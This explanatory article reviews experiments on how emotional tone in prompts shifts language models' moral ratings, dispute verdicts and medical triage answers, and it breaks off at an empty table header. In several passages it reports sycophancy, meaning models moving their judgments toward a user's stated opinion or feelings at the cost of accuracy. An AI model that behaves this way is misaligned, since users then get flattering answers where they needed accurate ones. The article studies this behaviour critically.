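# How the emotional tone of a conversation changes language models' judgments and advice

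## What it means for tone to change a judgment

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them for facts and for judgments, such as whether a friend behaved badly, how serious a symptom is, or what mark an essay deserves. These requests are seldom neutral in tone. The person asking may be frightened, and the people they describe have feelings too. Researchers have run a growing number of experiments to test whether emotional tone, meaning the feeling a text expresses or evokes, changes a model's answer when the facts stay the same. If it does, the model's judgment shows state dependence, meaning that it varies with the mood or history of the conversation.

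A researcher can ask a model to rate how acceptable it is to buy a purebred puppy from a breeder when the local shelter has dogs to give away, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researcher can then ask again with "Feeling pride" in front of the story, and a third time with "Feeling fear" instead. The story is otherwise the same in all three versions. If the neutral version gets a 4, the proud one a 5 and the fearful one a 3, then, chance aside, the added feeling must have changed the rating.

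*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for 4,678 contested situations from a forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, added one positive and one negative emotion to suit each situation (for the puppy, joy and remorse). Seven models, all released by the end of 2025, then rated the versions. Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1, the average changes were 0.12 up and 0.24 down. These numbers are hard to apply to ordinary use because each model saw all three versions of a situation in a single prompt, whereas a real user sends one. The prompt also told the model to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability, which invites a reaction to the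 emotion, though seeing the versions side by side could also push a model towards consistency.

### How a chat model uses the conversation

A chat model receives the facts of a case as part of one long string of text and has no separate record of them. The string contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message so far from both sides, and any document the user has pasted in. The program splits this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer string. The software stores intermediate results to avoid repeating calculations, but each new token is still, in effect, computed from the whole conversation.

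A model generates the "5" in a moral rating as it does any other token, by computing it from the preceding text. "Feeling pride" and "breeder" both enter that computation in the same way. Nothing in the model's design marks the first as tone and the second as evidence, so any ability to tell them apart comes from training.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing, where emotion words and moral verdicts often appear together. Saim and Jiang suggest that models pick up these associations without reasoning about feelings. This is plausible, but their experiment measures only the ratings, not where they come from. Next, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and adjust the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. This makes the model helpful and polite, but it can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree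 with or please the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, because people often prefer answers that take their side.

Sycophancy explains only some effects of tone. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's independent verdict on a dispute with the verdict it gives to a user involved in that dispute. It tested GPT-4o and models from the Qwen and Llama families. When the user expressed feelings, models were less likely to switch from a lenient independent verdict to a harsh one addressed to the user. That looks like sycophancy, or at least like the result of training that rewarded pleasing users. But a model can also rate a stranger in a third-party story differently when the stranger is proud, and sycophancy doesn't explain that because the user has no side in the story.

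Since any earlier text can matter, emotion can reach a verdict from several places:

- The user's own mood, as when someone mentions being furious and then asks a question.
- The feelings of a person in the case, like the puppy buyer's pride.
- Vivid description of suffering. A complaint about a landlord can state that the heating failed in January, or it can dwell on a child crying in the cold. Writers find it hard to add vividness without adding facts, which makes this one awkward to test.
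- The style of a text that the model has to grade. Two essays can make the same argument, one calmly and one in a rage.
- Earlier turns of the conversation, for instance ten messages of insults before an unrelated request.
- The model's trained manner. Developers can fine-tune a model, that is, train an existing model further on chosen examples, so that it sounds warm or cheerful. The tone is then there even when the user writes flatly.

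Experiments that vary different items on this list measure different things, and even a single item has different effects on different tasks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put one emotional sentence from the user before otherwise unchanged test questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly changed little, but it varied more on questions about social situations. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) also varies the user's mood, but in requests for advice. With the key details identical, distress in the user's messages made six commercial models, taken together, endorse premature decisions more strongly, although Claude Opus showed no significant effect. Tone has far more room to affect advice than mathematics, because a mathematics problem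 has one right answer however the user feels.

### Shift and flip rate

The shift is the average change in a rating, or in the rate of some decision, between the emotional and the neutral version of the same cases. If case $i$ gets rating $r_i$ in its neutral form and $r_i'$ in its emotional form, then over $n$ cases

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i' - r_i).$$

The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes between the two versions, in either direction. These numbers can disagree completely. Suppose a model rates ten invented cases, and a rating of 4 or more counts as "acceptable":

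| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral version | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Proud version | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Decision flips? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | |

Both times, the average rating is 3.8 and the model accepts five of the ten cases, so the shift is zero by either measure. But four people got a different verdict, a flip rate of 40%. Conversely, if every rating went from 5 to 6, the average would shift by a full point and no decision would change.

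This kind of cancellation occurs in Saim and Jiang's results. Negative emotions moved Qwen-3-30B's ratings by only 0.15 points on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.75. Individual ratings moved a good deal, some up and some down, so the average alone would make the model look steadier than it is.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a flip rate means little unless it is compared with how often the answer changes when the prompt is simply repeated. A test that adds an emotional passage also needs a control with a neutral passage of the same length. Flip rates also depend on the choice of cases. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies pushback from users rather than tone, reports flip effects about 40 percentage points larger on items near the model's decision boundary than on items where the model was certain. A test full of borderline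 cases will therefore make a model look less consistent than a test full of easy ones. The paper also notes that a flip rate does not distinguish between correcting a mistake and giving in to the user.

How a question is asked can affect a model's moral judgment more than how the story is told. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which four models judged the same moral conflicts in different narrations and under different instructions. Superficial noise in the text had little effect, a change in point of view had a large one, and changes in how the question was asked altered the most judgments. Two experiments on tone can therefore disagree because the models were asked for a number in one and a verdict in the other.

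Researchers also use the word "flip" for different quantities. Saim and Jiang report flips in up to 20% of cases on a second dataset, where each claim appears in two reasonable and two unreasonable variants. They count a flip when adding an emotion changes which pair has the higher average rating. This rate doesn't measure how many individual decisions changed.

### Incidental and informative emotion

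A teacher complains to a chatbot about a late train and then asks it to mark a geometry proof. The teacher's irritation is an incidental emotion, meaning one that has no bearing on the right answer, so the proof deserves the same mark whether or not the train was late.

Suppose a man backs his car into a neighbour's fence, feels terrible about it and owns up that evening. His remorse is informative emotion because it is some evidence that he did not mean to do the damage, which is relevant to judging what he did. Saim and Jiang found that remorse tended to raise a model's acceptability ratings, although it is a negative emotion. It also tended to raise the ratings given by all four people who rated a sample of the situations.

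Many cases are hard to place on either side of this division. In one situation from the dataset, a parent cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet. If "Out of fear" is added at the start, the parent may have seen messages from a stranger, in which case the fear is evidence of a real danger and partly justifies the act. Or the parent may simply be an anxious person. Saim and Jiang regard the emotions they add as not directly tied to the act, and they left out any explanation of why the narrator felt them. But one of their four sentence templates was "Out of [emotion]", which ties the feeling to the act by stating a motive. A model that raised its rating here might be making a sensible inference or reacting to a word, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

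Any shift beyond chance is an error when the emotion is incidental, but a model may be wrong not to shift when the emotion is informative. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small shifts reflect robustness or a failure to pick up relevant cues, and their data are not enough to tell.

Psychologists make a related distinction between integral emotion, which arises from the thing a person is judging, and incidental emotion, which arises from something else. Integral emotion is not always good evidence. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of people who drive because they are afraid to fly, although driving the same distance is more likely to kill them.

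### Affect-as-information

Experimenters borrow the theory of affect-as-information, or feelings-as-information, from psychology. Schwarz (2010) sets it out in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*. According to the theory, people making a judgment in effect ask themselves how they feel about the matter and treat the answer as evidence. That evidence is often useful. If Tom feels good on seeing Susan, he can learn something from the feeling about his response to her. But the good feeling may come from the weather, and people notice their feelings more readily than they notice what caused them.

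Schwarz and Clore tested this by telephone in 1983. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and first asked about the weather. Once people attributed their low mood to the rain, they stopped treating it as evidence about their lives. In a companion experiment, participants recalled a sad or happy event in a small, unusual room, and the experimenters told some of them that the room made people feel depressed. For those participants, sadness no longer lowered life satisfaction, even though they had just recalled a sad event. This is evidence against a rival theory that a bad mood lowers satisfaction by bringing bad memories to mind.

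Schwarz's theory is about the judge's own feelings, but in the puppy case the pride belongs to the buyer, and a human judge can learn that someone is proud without feeling proud. The theory also doesn't say what would count as a mood in a language model, although *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. So when pleasant words go with higher ratings, the result may reflect only an association between words, even though it matches the theory. Testing for discounting would be more informative. Researchers could tell the model that the user's anger is about a train and see whether the effect disappears.

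Under the theory, good feelings do not always lead to favorable judgments. Schwarz describes an experiment in which happy and sad people listed the names of birds. Happy people stopped sooner than sad people when asked whether they were satisfied with what they had done, but went on longer when asked whether they were enjoying the task. Mood can also work by contrast. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of this research, cites a study in which people found funny film clips better after a distressing film than after a cheerful one. Equally unpleasant feelings can also have different effects. Lerner and colleagues report that fear made people pessimistic about future risks, while anger made them optimistic. An experiment that sorts emotions only into positive and negative will obscure such differences.

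Two accounts of moral judgment usually appear alongside this theory. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that people normally reach a verdict by quick intuition and reason afterwards to defend it. In Greene's dual-process account, which Greene and Young (2020) review, automatic emotional responses compete with deliberate weighing of costs and benefits. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, because the push sets off a stronger emotional response. Both accounts describe people, and they bear on models indirectly, through the human writing that models learn from.

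Even in people, incidental feelings may have only a slight effect on moral judgment. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished studies that induced disgust around the time of a moral judgment, and found that it made judgments only slightly more severe. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) found a larger effect, 0.40 standard deviations, across 101 studies. But 49 of those studies were correlational, and a correlation between being easily disgusted and being morally strict tells us little about how momentary disgust affects a judgment.

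## Experiments on moral verdicts

Some language models change their moral verdicts a good deal when emotion is added to a story, while others barely change theirs. Research on people gives little reason to expect incidental feelings to have much effect on such verdicts. The results for models also depend on whose feelings the text describes. Experimenters have varied the feelings of the person who acts, the suffering of people that person could help, the narrator's attitude, and the feelings a model reports for itself.

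### Feelings of the person who acts

In Saim and Jiang's experiment with the puppy buyer, the added emotion belongs to the person whose act the model rates. They used twelve emotions, preferring intense ones such as anger to milder ones such as annoyance. Six were positive (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief) and six were negative (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness). The table gives the average shift on the 1–7 scale for the 4,678 contested situations, first with all twelve emotions and then without relief and remorse.

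| Model | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Positive, without relief | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | +1.24 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | +1.24 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | +0.90 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | +1.01 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | +0.60 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | +0.23 | −0.47 |
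| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.01 | −0.37 |

Saim and Jiang summarise their results by saying that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative emotions lower it. Only four of the seven models showed both effects across all twelve emotions. Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B gave slightly higher ratings when the emotion was negative, and Gemini-3-Flash gave slightly lower ones when it was positive. These exceptions disappear when relief and remorse are excluded, and every model then fits the summary, though the shifts of +0.01 and −0.04 are practically zero.

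Remorse tended to raise ratings and relief tended to lower them. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator expected trouble, and so knew the act was questionable, whereas a remorseful narrator acknowledges a wrong and invites forgiveness. Pride and joy sometimes lowered ratings too, perhaps because they make the narrator look callous. Compassion produced the largest increases. Simply matching pleasant words to high marks would not produce this pattern, but a model could have learned it from human writing, which also pairs remorse with forgiveness, without reasoning about motives.

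The shifts also occur in situations where most people agree about the moral rule. Llama-3.1-8B's judgments moved by +1.18 and −0.87 in these cases, somewhat more than in the contested ones. The judgments of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash again barely changed.

### Reasonable and unreasonable claims

A second dataset, of 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, gives a firmer standard of correctness. The claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is her birthday, because his brother died, or because she cheated on him. The dataset labels the first two claims reasonable and the last two unreasonable. Saim and Jiang gave all four claims the same pair of emotions, so the emotions did not differ between reasonable and unreasonable claims.

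In the worked example of a flip, the reasonable claims average 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0. After a negative emotion, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5, so the unreasonable claims now average higher. The highest flip rate comes from a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which flips 20% of the 252 groups, or about 50, under negative emotions.

Qwen-3-8B came close, at 18% under positive emotions and 19% under negative ones. The rates were 14% and 16% for GPT-OSS-20B, 7% and 7% for Llama-3.3-70B, 4% and 3% for GPT-5.1, and 3% and 4% for both Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3-30B. Saim and Jiang report no noise floor, and two averages that start close together can switch order if a single rating changes by one point. The lowest rates could therefore be mostly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for rates near 20%, especially because they ran the models at a setting that keeps random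 variation low.

Another of their measures, "collapse", is the share of groups in which the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims narrowed at all. It reached 58% for Gemini-3-Flash under negative emotions. Random variation would narrow a gap about as often as widen it, so a rate near one half is little evidence of an effect by itself.

Negative emotions lowered ratings of reasonable claims more than ratings of unreasonable ones. Anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by 2.02 points on average. It's hard to see why being angry should make someone's claim to a birthday dinner that much weaker. A model might be lowering its rating because of how the claim is expressed, which is separate from whether the claim is justified.

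### How much the study can support

The everyday situations have no such standard, and the emotion may be informative. A person who acts out of compassion has a better motive than one who acts out of disgust, and a careful human judge would take this into account. The table therefore measures how much each model responds to the emotions, and not all of that response is necessarily error.

Saim and Jiang's method of assigning emotions probably made the shifts larger. GPT-5.1 chose a pair of emotions for each situation, following instructions to pick ones that were plausible for the narrator and would create a strong moral contrast. Randomly assigned emotions might have produced smaller shifts. The method also makes emotions harder to compare, because GPT-5.1 matched remorse and anger with different situations, so their averages reflect differences in the situations as well as the emotions.

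GPT-5.1 wrote the altered versions and was also one of the seven models tested. Models can favour text they wrote themselves, so other researchers exclude the model that wrote the material from the test. It isn't clear in which direction this would shift GPT-5.1's ratings here, but its small shifts would be more convincing if a different model had written the altered versions.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Four annotators rated 100 of the situations in all three versions. Their average rating rose from 3.82 for the original to 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one, yet Saim and Jiang conclude that humans do not show the systematic shifts found in models. The rise of 0.20 under positive emotions is larger than GPT-5.1's 0.12. Negative emotions lowered one annotator's ratings by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85, and with only four people,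 replacing one could change the sign of the average shift.

### Vivid suffering in a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put the emotion in the dilemma itself. In each dilemma, helping someone requires breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the model must choose whether to kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them. The emotional version adds the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording". Other versions spell out the good consequences of breaking the rule, or make the hostages the reader's own family.

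Sauter and Schirmer wrote 138 emotional versions with the help of GPT-4o, checked them by hand, and ran 22 models from six developers. Each model answered every version 60 times, each time in a fresh session, across three wordings of the question and both orders of the options. They used these answers to estimate the probability that the model would choose to break the rule. The shift is the change in that probability. This procedure is sounder than a single rating because it averages out much of the randomness and the model never sees the two versions side by side.

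Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule. Across the three kinds of change, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, with the emotional ones towards the lower end. On the scenarios that had all three kinds of change, the emotional version shifted Meta's models by an average of 4.0 points, Anthropic's by 7.2 and OpenAI's by 8.2. Vivid suffering added more where the rule was "do not deprive of freedom" (9.0 points) than where it was "do not kill" (4.7).

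Models that strongly favoured keeping the rule in the plain version shifted about as much as the undecided ones. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the plain dilemmas but often reversed their choice when the description became emotional or the consequences were made explicit. A test that uses only plain dilemmas can therefore overstate how stable a model's judgments are.

The experiment's design partly determined the direction of the effect. Sauter and Schirmer described only the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. They cite research in which vivid descriptions of the harm done by the act itself made people stricter. A version that emphasized the gang leader's terror might have made the models stricter too. The experiment is evidence that models respond to the suffering described to them, but it doesn't show that emotion in general makes them permissive.

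The shift is also hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, the emotional versions average 49 words against 36 for the plain ones, and there is no neutral control, so some of the change may come from the added length. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes. Second, the added words carry facts. A recording of screams, for example, is evidence that the hostages are alive and in distress, which makes rescue more urgent, so here too the emotion provides at least some information relevant to the verdict.

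### Why people shifted in one study and not the other

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Participants chose to break the rule 57% of the time in the plain versions, and vivid descriptions of suffering raised this by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4 to 18). Making the beneficiary a relative or friend had a slightly larger effect, and spelling out the consequences had a smaller one. On this evidence, people respond to emotional description at least as much as the models do, whereas Saim and Jiang present their human raters as steadier than models.

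The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Saim and Jiang looked for verdicts that went up with positive emotions and down with negative ones, and their annotators did not follow that pattern. A narrator's fear or sadness can count for or against him, so readers may differ in how they take it, whereas the hostage's screams in the second experiment count in only one direction. If people respond to what a feeling implies about the case, they should show a clear average shift in the second experiment and mixed responses in the first, which is roughly what happened.

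The procedures differed too. Saim and Jiang's annotators each rated all three versions of a situation, so they may have noticed that only one word had changed and decided to be consistent. In the survey, each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so they could not compare versions. The instructions also told participants to go with their gut feeling and not to overthink, which probably increased the influence of emotion. The survey used only 20 dilemmas and its sample was mostly young and European, but its 132 participants are a much better basis for an average than Saim and Jiang's four annotators.

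Models and people can shift by similar amounts on average but on different dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer ranked the 20 dilemmas by how far people shifted and compared this with the ranking for each model. For the emotional versions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.11 for GPT-5.1 and −0.33 for Qwen3-4B. With so few dilemmas, only the GPT-4o-mini correlation is distinguishable from zero.

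In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety reversed the choice of some GPT-4-series and Claude models. In dilemmas about assisted death, describing the patient's agony shifted people's judgments but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' lack of change to safety training. Models' judgments also hardly changed when the story contained an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, although people's judgments changed a great deal.

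### How a narrator sounds, and what a user thinks

Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are involved in it, and the wording of their account signals guilt or confidence even when they name no emotion. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, tests how such wording affects models' verdicts on 2,939 disputes posted to the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered the posts, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The researchers did not use Gemini as a judge because it might have favoured its own text.

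In one post, a man's girlfriend, who gets anxious after caffeine, asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. The original post ends by asking whether he was wrong to question her, and three of the four models blamed no one. The altered version describes the same events but ends with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models blamed him in this version, and Claude 3.7 called him paternalistic.

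The direction of this effect was typical, but its size was not. Across all the disputes, self-justifying language raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised it by 4.3 points. If the models had simply been flattering the narrator, self-justification should have helped him. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models in effect assess credibility, treating self-criticism as honest disclosure and self-defence as suspicious.

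These persuasive changes flipped 10.8% of verdicts. The reported noise floor is 8.3%, the share of disputes on which three runs of the original post did not all agree. That standard is too strict, because the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of those three, and chance would produce fewer disagreements of that kind. A better baseline is the set of versions to which Gemini added one irrelevant sentence, for example about the weather. Those flipped 8.1% of verdicts, while self-criticism flipped 10.5% and self-justification 11.0%, so the narrator's attitude accounts for two or three flips per hundred disputes beyond what an irrelevant sentence causes.

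Retelling the whole story had a much larger effect. When Gemini rewrote posts in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", 27.3% of verdicts flipped. The rewriting removes the narrator's pleading or self-doubting voice, but it also changes how close the reader feels to each person and how clear each person's intentions are, so the flips can't be attributed to tone alone.

The result for self-criticism may be compatible with what Saim and Jiang found for remorse, although the two look opposed. The sentence Gemini added, along the lines of "I feel like I messed up here", expresses regret but also concedes the point the model has to decide. Blame also differs from unacceptability, since a judge can hold someone at fault and think better of him for admitting it. One of the published examples even supports Saim and Jiang. To make a narrator sound self-justifying, Gemini deleted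 the words "I felt bad for blowing up", so the version without remorse drew more blame.

Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped most often, at 54.0% and 50.6% respectively across all the changes to the text, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. This is compatible with Saim and Jiang's finding that ratings also shift on widely agreed norms. A rating can fall by half a point in any scenario, but the verdict changes only if the rating started near the threshold between verdicts.

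A user can also state a verdict outright instead of hinting at one. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) gave the three sizes of GPT-5.4 (flagship, mini and nano) 25 ambiguous scenarios, such as an analyst who uses unapproved software because he thinks it reduces errors. The models rated each scenario from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), 33 times with no opinion from the user and 33 times with each of four user opinions. Two of the opinions were mild, with a rating of −2 or +2. The other two were strong, with a rating of −5 or +5 and a claim that there was a clear consensus.

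The test asks whether the model's rating moved closer to the user's. If $B$ is the average rating without an opinion, $I$ the average with one and $T$ the user's rating, the measure for a scenario is

$$\psi = |B - T| - |I - T|,$$

which is positive when the model moved towards the user. A model that starts at −2 and moves to −4 after the user says −5 scores $3 - 1 = 2$.

Disapproval shifted the models' ratings most reliably. For the flagship model, Zhou and colleagues found statistically supported shifts in three of five moral domains under each of the two negative opinions, in one domain under the mild positive opinion, and in none under the strong positive opinion. None of the three models moved reliably towards +5. Most starting ratings were below zero, with much more room to rise than to fall, so lack of room can't explain this. The strong opinions differed from the mild ones in both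 the number and the claim of consensus, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Each domain also has only five scenarios, and a few entries in the published tables have inconsistent signs, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

The experiment with stated ratings helps to interpret the ones on tone, although a rating is an opinion and need not carry any feeling. If the models were only agreeing with the user, praise should shift their verdicts as much as condemnation does, but the models in both this experiment and the Reddit study were somewhat easier to move towards condemnation. In the Reddit disputes, additions meant to increase the narrator's blame flipped slightly more verdicts than additions meant to reduce it (11.4% against 10.2%). Sauter and Schirmer's models became more willing to break a rule, but the emotional detail in that study concerned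 people in need of help, so refusing to act would also have harmed someone.

### Asking a model how it feels

The emotion can also come from the model's own output. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a game from economics for studying punishment by bystanders. One player divides 30 points between himself and a second player, either equally or in his own favour, up to a split of 20 to 10. An observer with 10 points can give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer gains nothing in return, so giving up points is a sign that he will accept a loss to enforce fairness.

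The observers were 1,017 Chinese adults and 4,068 "agents". To create the agents, the study prompted four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) once for each human participant, giving the model that person's age, gender and personality scores. The large number of agents makes the estimates for these four models precise, but the results may not apply to other models. Before choosing, every observer rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to +100.

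The models punished more than people. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The models began punishing often at a split of 16 to 14, and their punishment fell less as its cost rose. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. Among unfair splits, lower pleasantness ratings went with more punishment, and the correlation was much stronger for o3-mini (−0.73) and DeepSeek-R1 (−0.62) than for people (−0.19).

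These correlations do not show that emotion caused the punishment. They control for the cost of punishing but not for the degree of unfairness, which could both lower the reported feeling and raise punishment. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking about feelings, and found that asking increased punishment. It roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish and multiplied the odds for DeepSeek-R1 by more than five. The effect was also larger for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 than for people, and about the same for o3-mini as for people.

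Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that models use emotion to decide. The experiment shows that asking models to report feelings changes what they do next, but it is less clear that an emotional state causes the change. A model that has just rated pleasantness very low has that rating in its context, and punishment is a natural continuation. The question may also have directed more attention to the unfairness of the split. Liu and colleagues had some human participants solve simple sums in the same format, and this did not increase punishment. They did not run that control on the models, so any intermediate question might have had some effect on them.

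Whichever explanation is right, a developer who has a model describe its reaction before it gives a verdict, hoping for a more thoughtful answer, may get a harsher verdict.

### Larger models and reasoning

Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. The contrast between the small open models and GPT-5.1 supports this conclusion. So do the two Llama models' results for positive emotions, where the shift is 0.92 for the less capable model and 0.47 for the more capable one. For negative emotions, the two Llamas differ by only 0.07 points.

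Sauter and Schirmer report the opposite for open models. Vivid descriptions of suffering shifted the answers of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by 4.6 percentage points on average, and those of larger models by 9.2. The larger group contains only four models, two of them versions of DeepSeek-V3, so this is weak evidence of a trend. A possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that small models react to a single emotive word at least as readily as large ones, but a longer description of suffering has its full effect only on a model that connects it to the choice.

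Qwen-3-8B and GPT-5.1 appear in both studies, but the gap between them varies greatly with the method. In Saim and Jiang's test, Qwen-3-8B shifted about ten times as far as GPT-5.1 under positive emotions and nearly five times as far under negative ones. In Sauter and Schirmer's, vivid suffering moved Qwen-3-8B by 6.8 percentage points, less than twice GPT-5.1's 3.7. The scales differ, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. But Saim and Jiang's rating prompt told the models to consider the emotions, which could well widen the gap if small models follow that instruction more literally.

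GPT-5.1 is among the steadier models in both. Sauter and Schirmer also found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek shifted more. This suggests that how a developer trains a model matters at least as much as the model's size. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with a modest advantage for the strongest models. The GPT-5.4 flagship moved reliably towards the user in 7 of 20 combinations of opinion and moral domain, compared with 11 for mini and 10 for nano. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these experiments, none of which covers a model released in the second half of 2026.

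Sauter and Schirmer tested two models with and without a written chain of reasoning before the answer, and the emotional shift hardly changed. It went from 3.7 to 3.1 percentage points in GPT-5.1 and from 6.8 to 6.3 in Qwen3-8B. In Liu and colleagues' game, punishment was more closely tied to reported emotion in the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, than in the other two. Their decisions also depended more on cost, and their overall behaviour was closer to that of people. These are differences between separate models, however, so reasoning may not be the cause.

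Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied how they put the question to four reasoning models on a sample of the Reddit disputes, and 19.4% of verdicts still flipped. They also examined the written reasoning of three of these models for signs of rechecking, such as weighing a second interpretation. The models agreed on 24.6% of verdicts where there was a lot of rechecking, compared with 81.7% where there was none. Rechecking seems to be a sign that a case is hard, and it did not bring the models to the same answer.

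## Experiments on medical, financial and academic decisions

Decisions about patients, loans and grades are easier to check than moral verdicts because a doctor's judgment or a written rule can provide the right answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with doctors' judgments and found that adding a few words such as "really" to patients' messages lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten percentage points. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, checked eight models' decisions on loans, emergency priority and grade appeals against written rules and found that stories of desperate hardship made almost no difference.

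### Rewording patients' messages

Gourabathina and colleagues tested language models on triage, the decision about how much care a patient needs. For each case, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test, scan or referral. The benchmark draws on four datasets, but the researchers changed the tone only in the two that contain patients' own messages. One comes from a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions, and the other pairs each summary of a cancer case with a message from the patient.

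GPT-4o rewrote each message in two ways. The "colourful" version adds mild intensifiers, and the "uncertain" version adds hedges such as "maybe" or "I think". For a patient whose arms sometimes ache when she sneezes, the colourful message begins "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", and the uncertain one replaces "Should I be worried?!" with "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" The added emotion is faint because the instructions prohibited capital letters and words like "URGENT".

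Ten physicians answered the same three questions. Three of them read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer to the original message counted as correct for the rewritten versions too. The five models were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, which Google built for medical use. All are well behind the best models of late 2026.

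On the original cases from all four datasets, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. MedGemma's accuracy never fell by more than 3.62 points, but it started at only 74.2%. On the patients' messages alone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 80%. The starting point differs from 91.7% because that figure includes the two datasets without tone changes.

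The physicians' accuracy also fell, by about five points under colourful tone. But each physician who read an original message also helped decide its correct answer, which raised the physicians' score on the originals. Other physicians read the rewritten versions, so the score would have dropped somewhat even if tone had no effect on them.

A change of tone can also change the medical facts, since a patient who writes "very painful" instead of "painful" is reporting more pain. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. They report that physicians' accuracy on those cases rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. These figures average two changes to tone with two changes to gender (swapping the patient's gender, and removing the words that reveal it). The table separates them, using the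 study's results for each decision.

| Change in accuracy (points) | All four changes | Tone only | Gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
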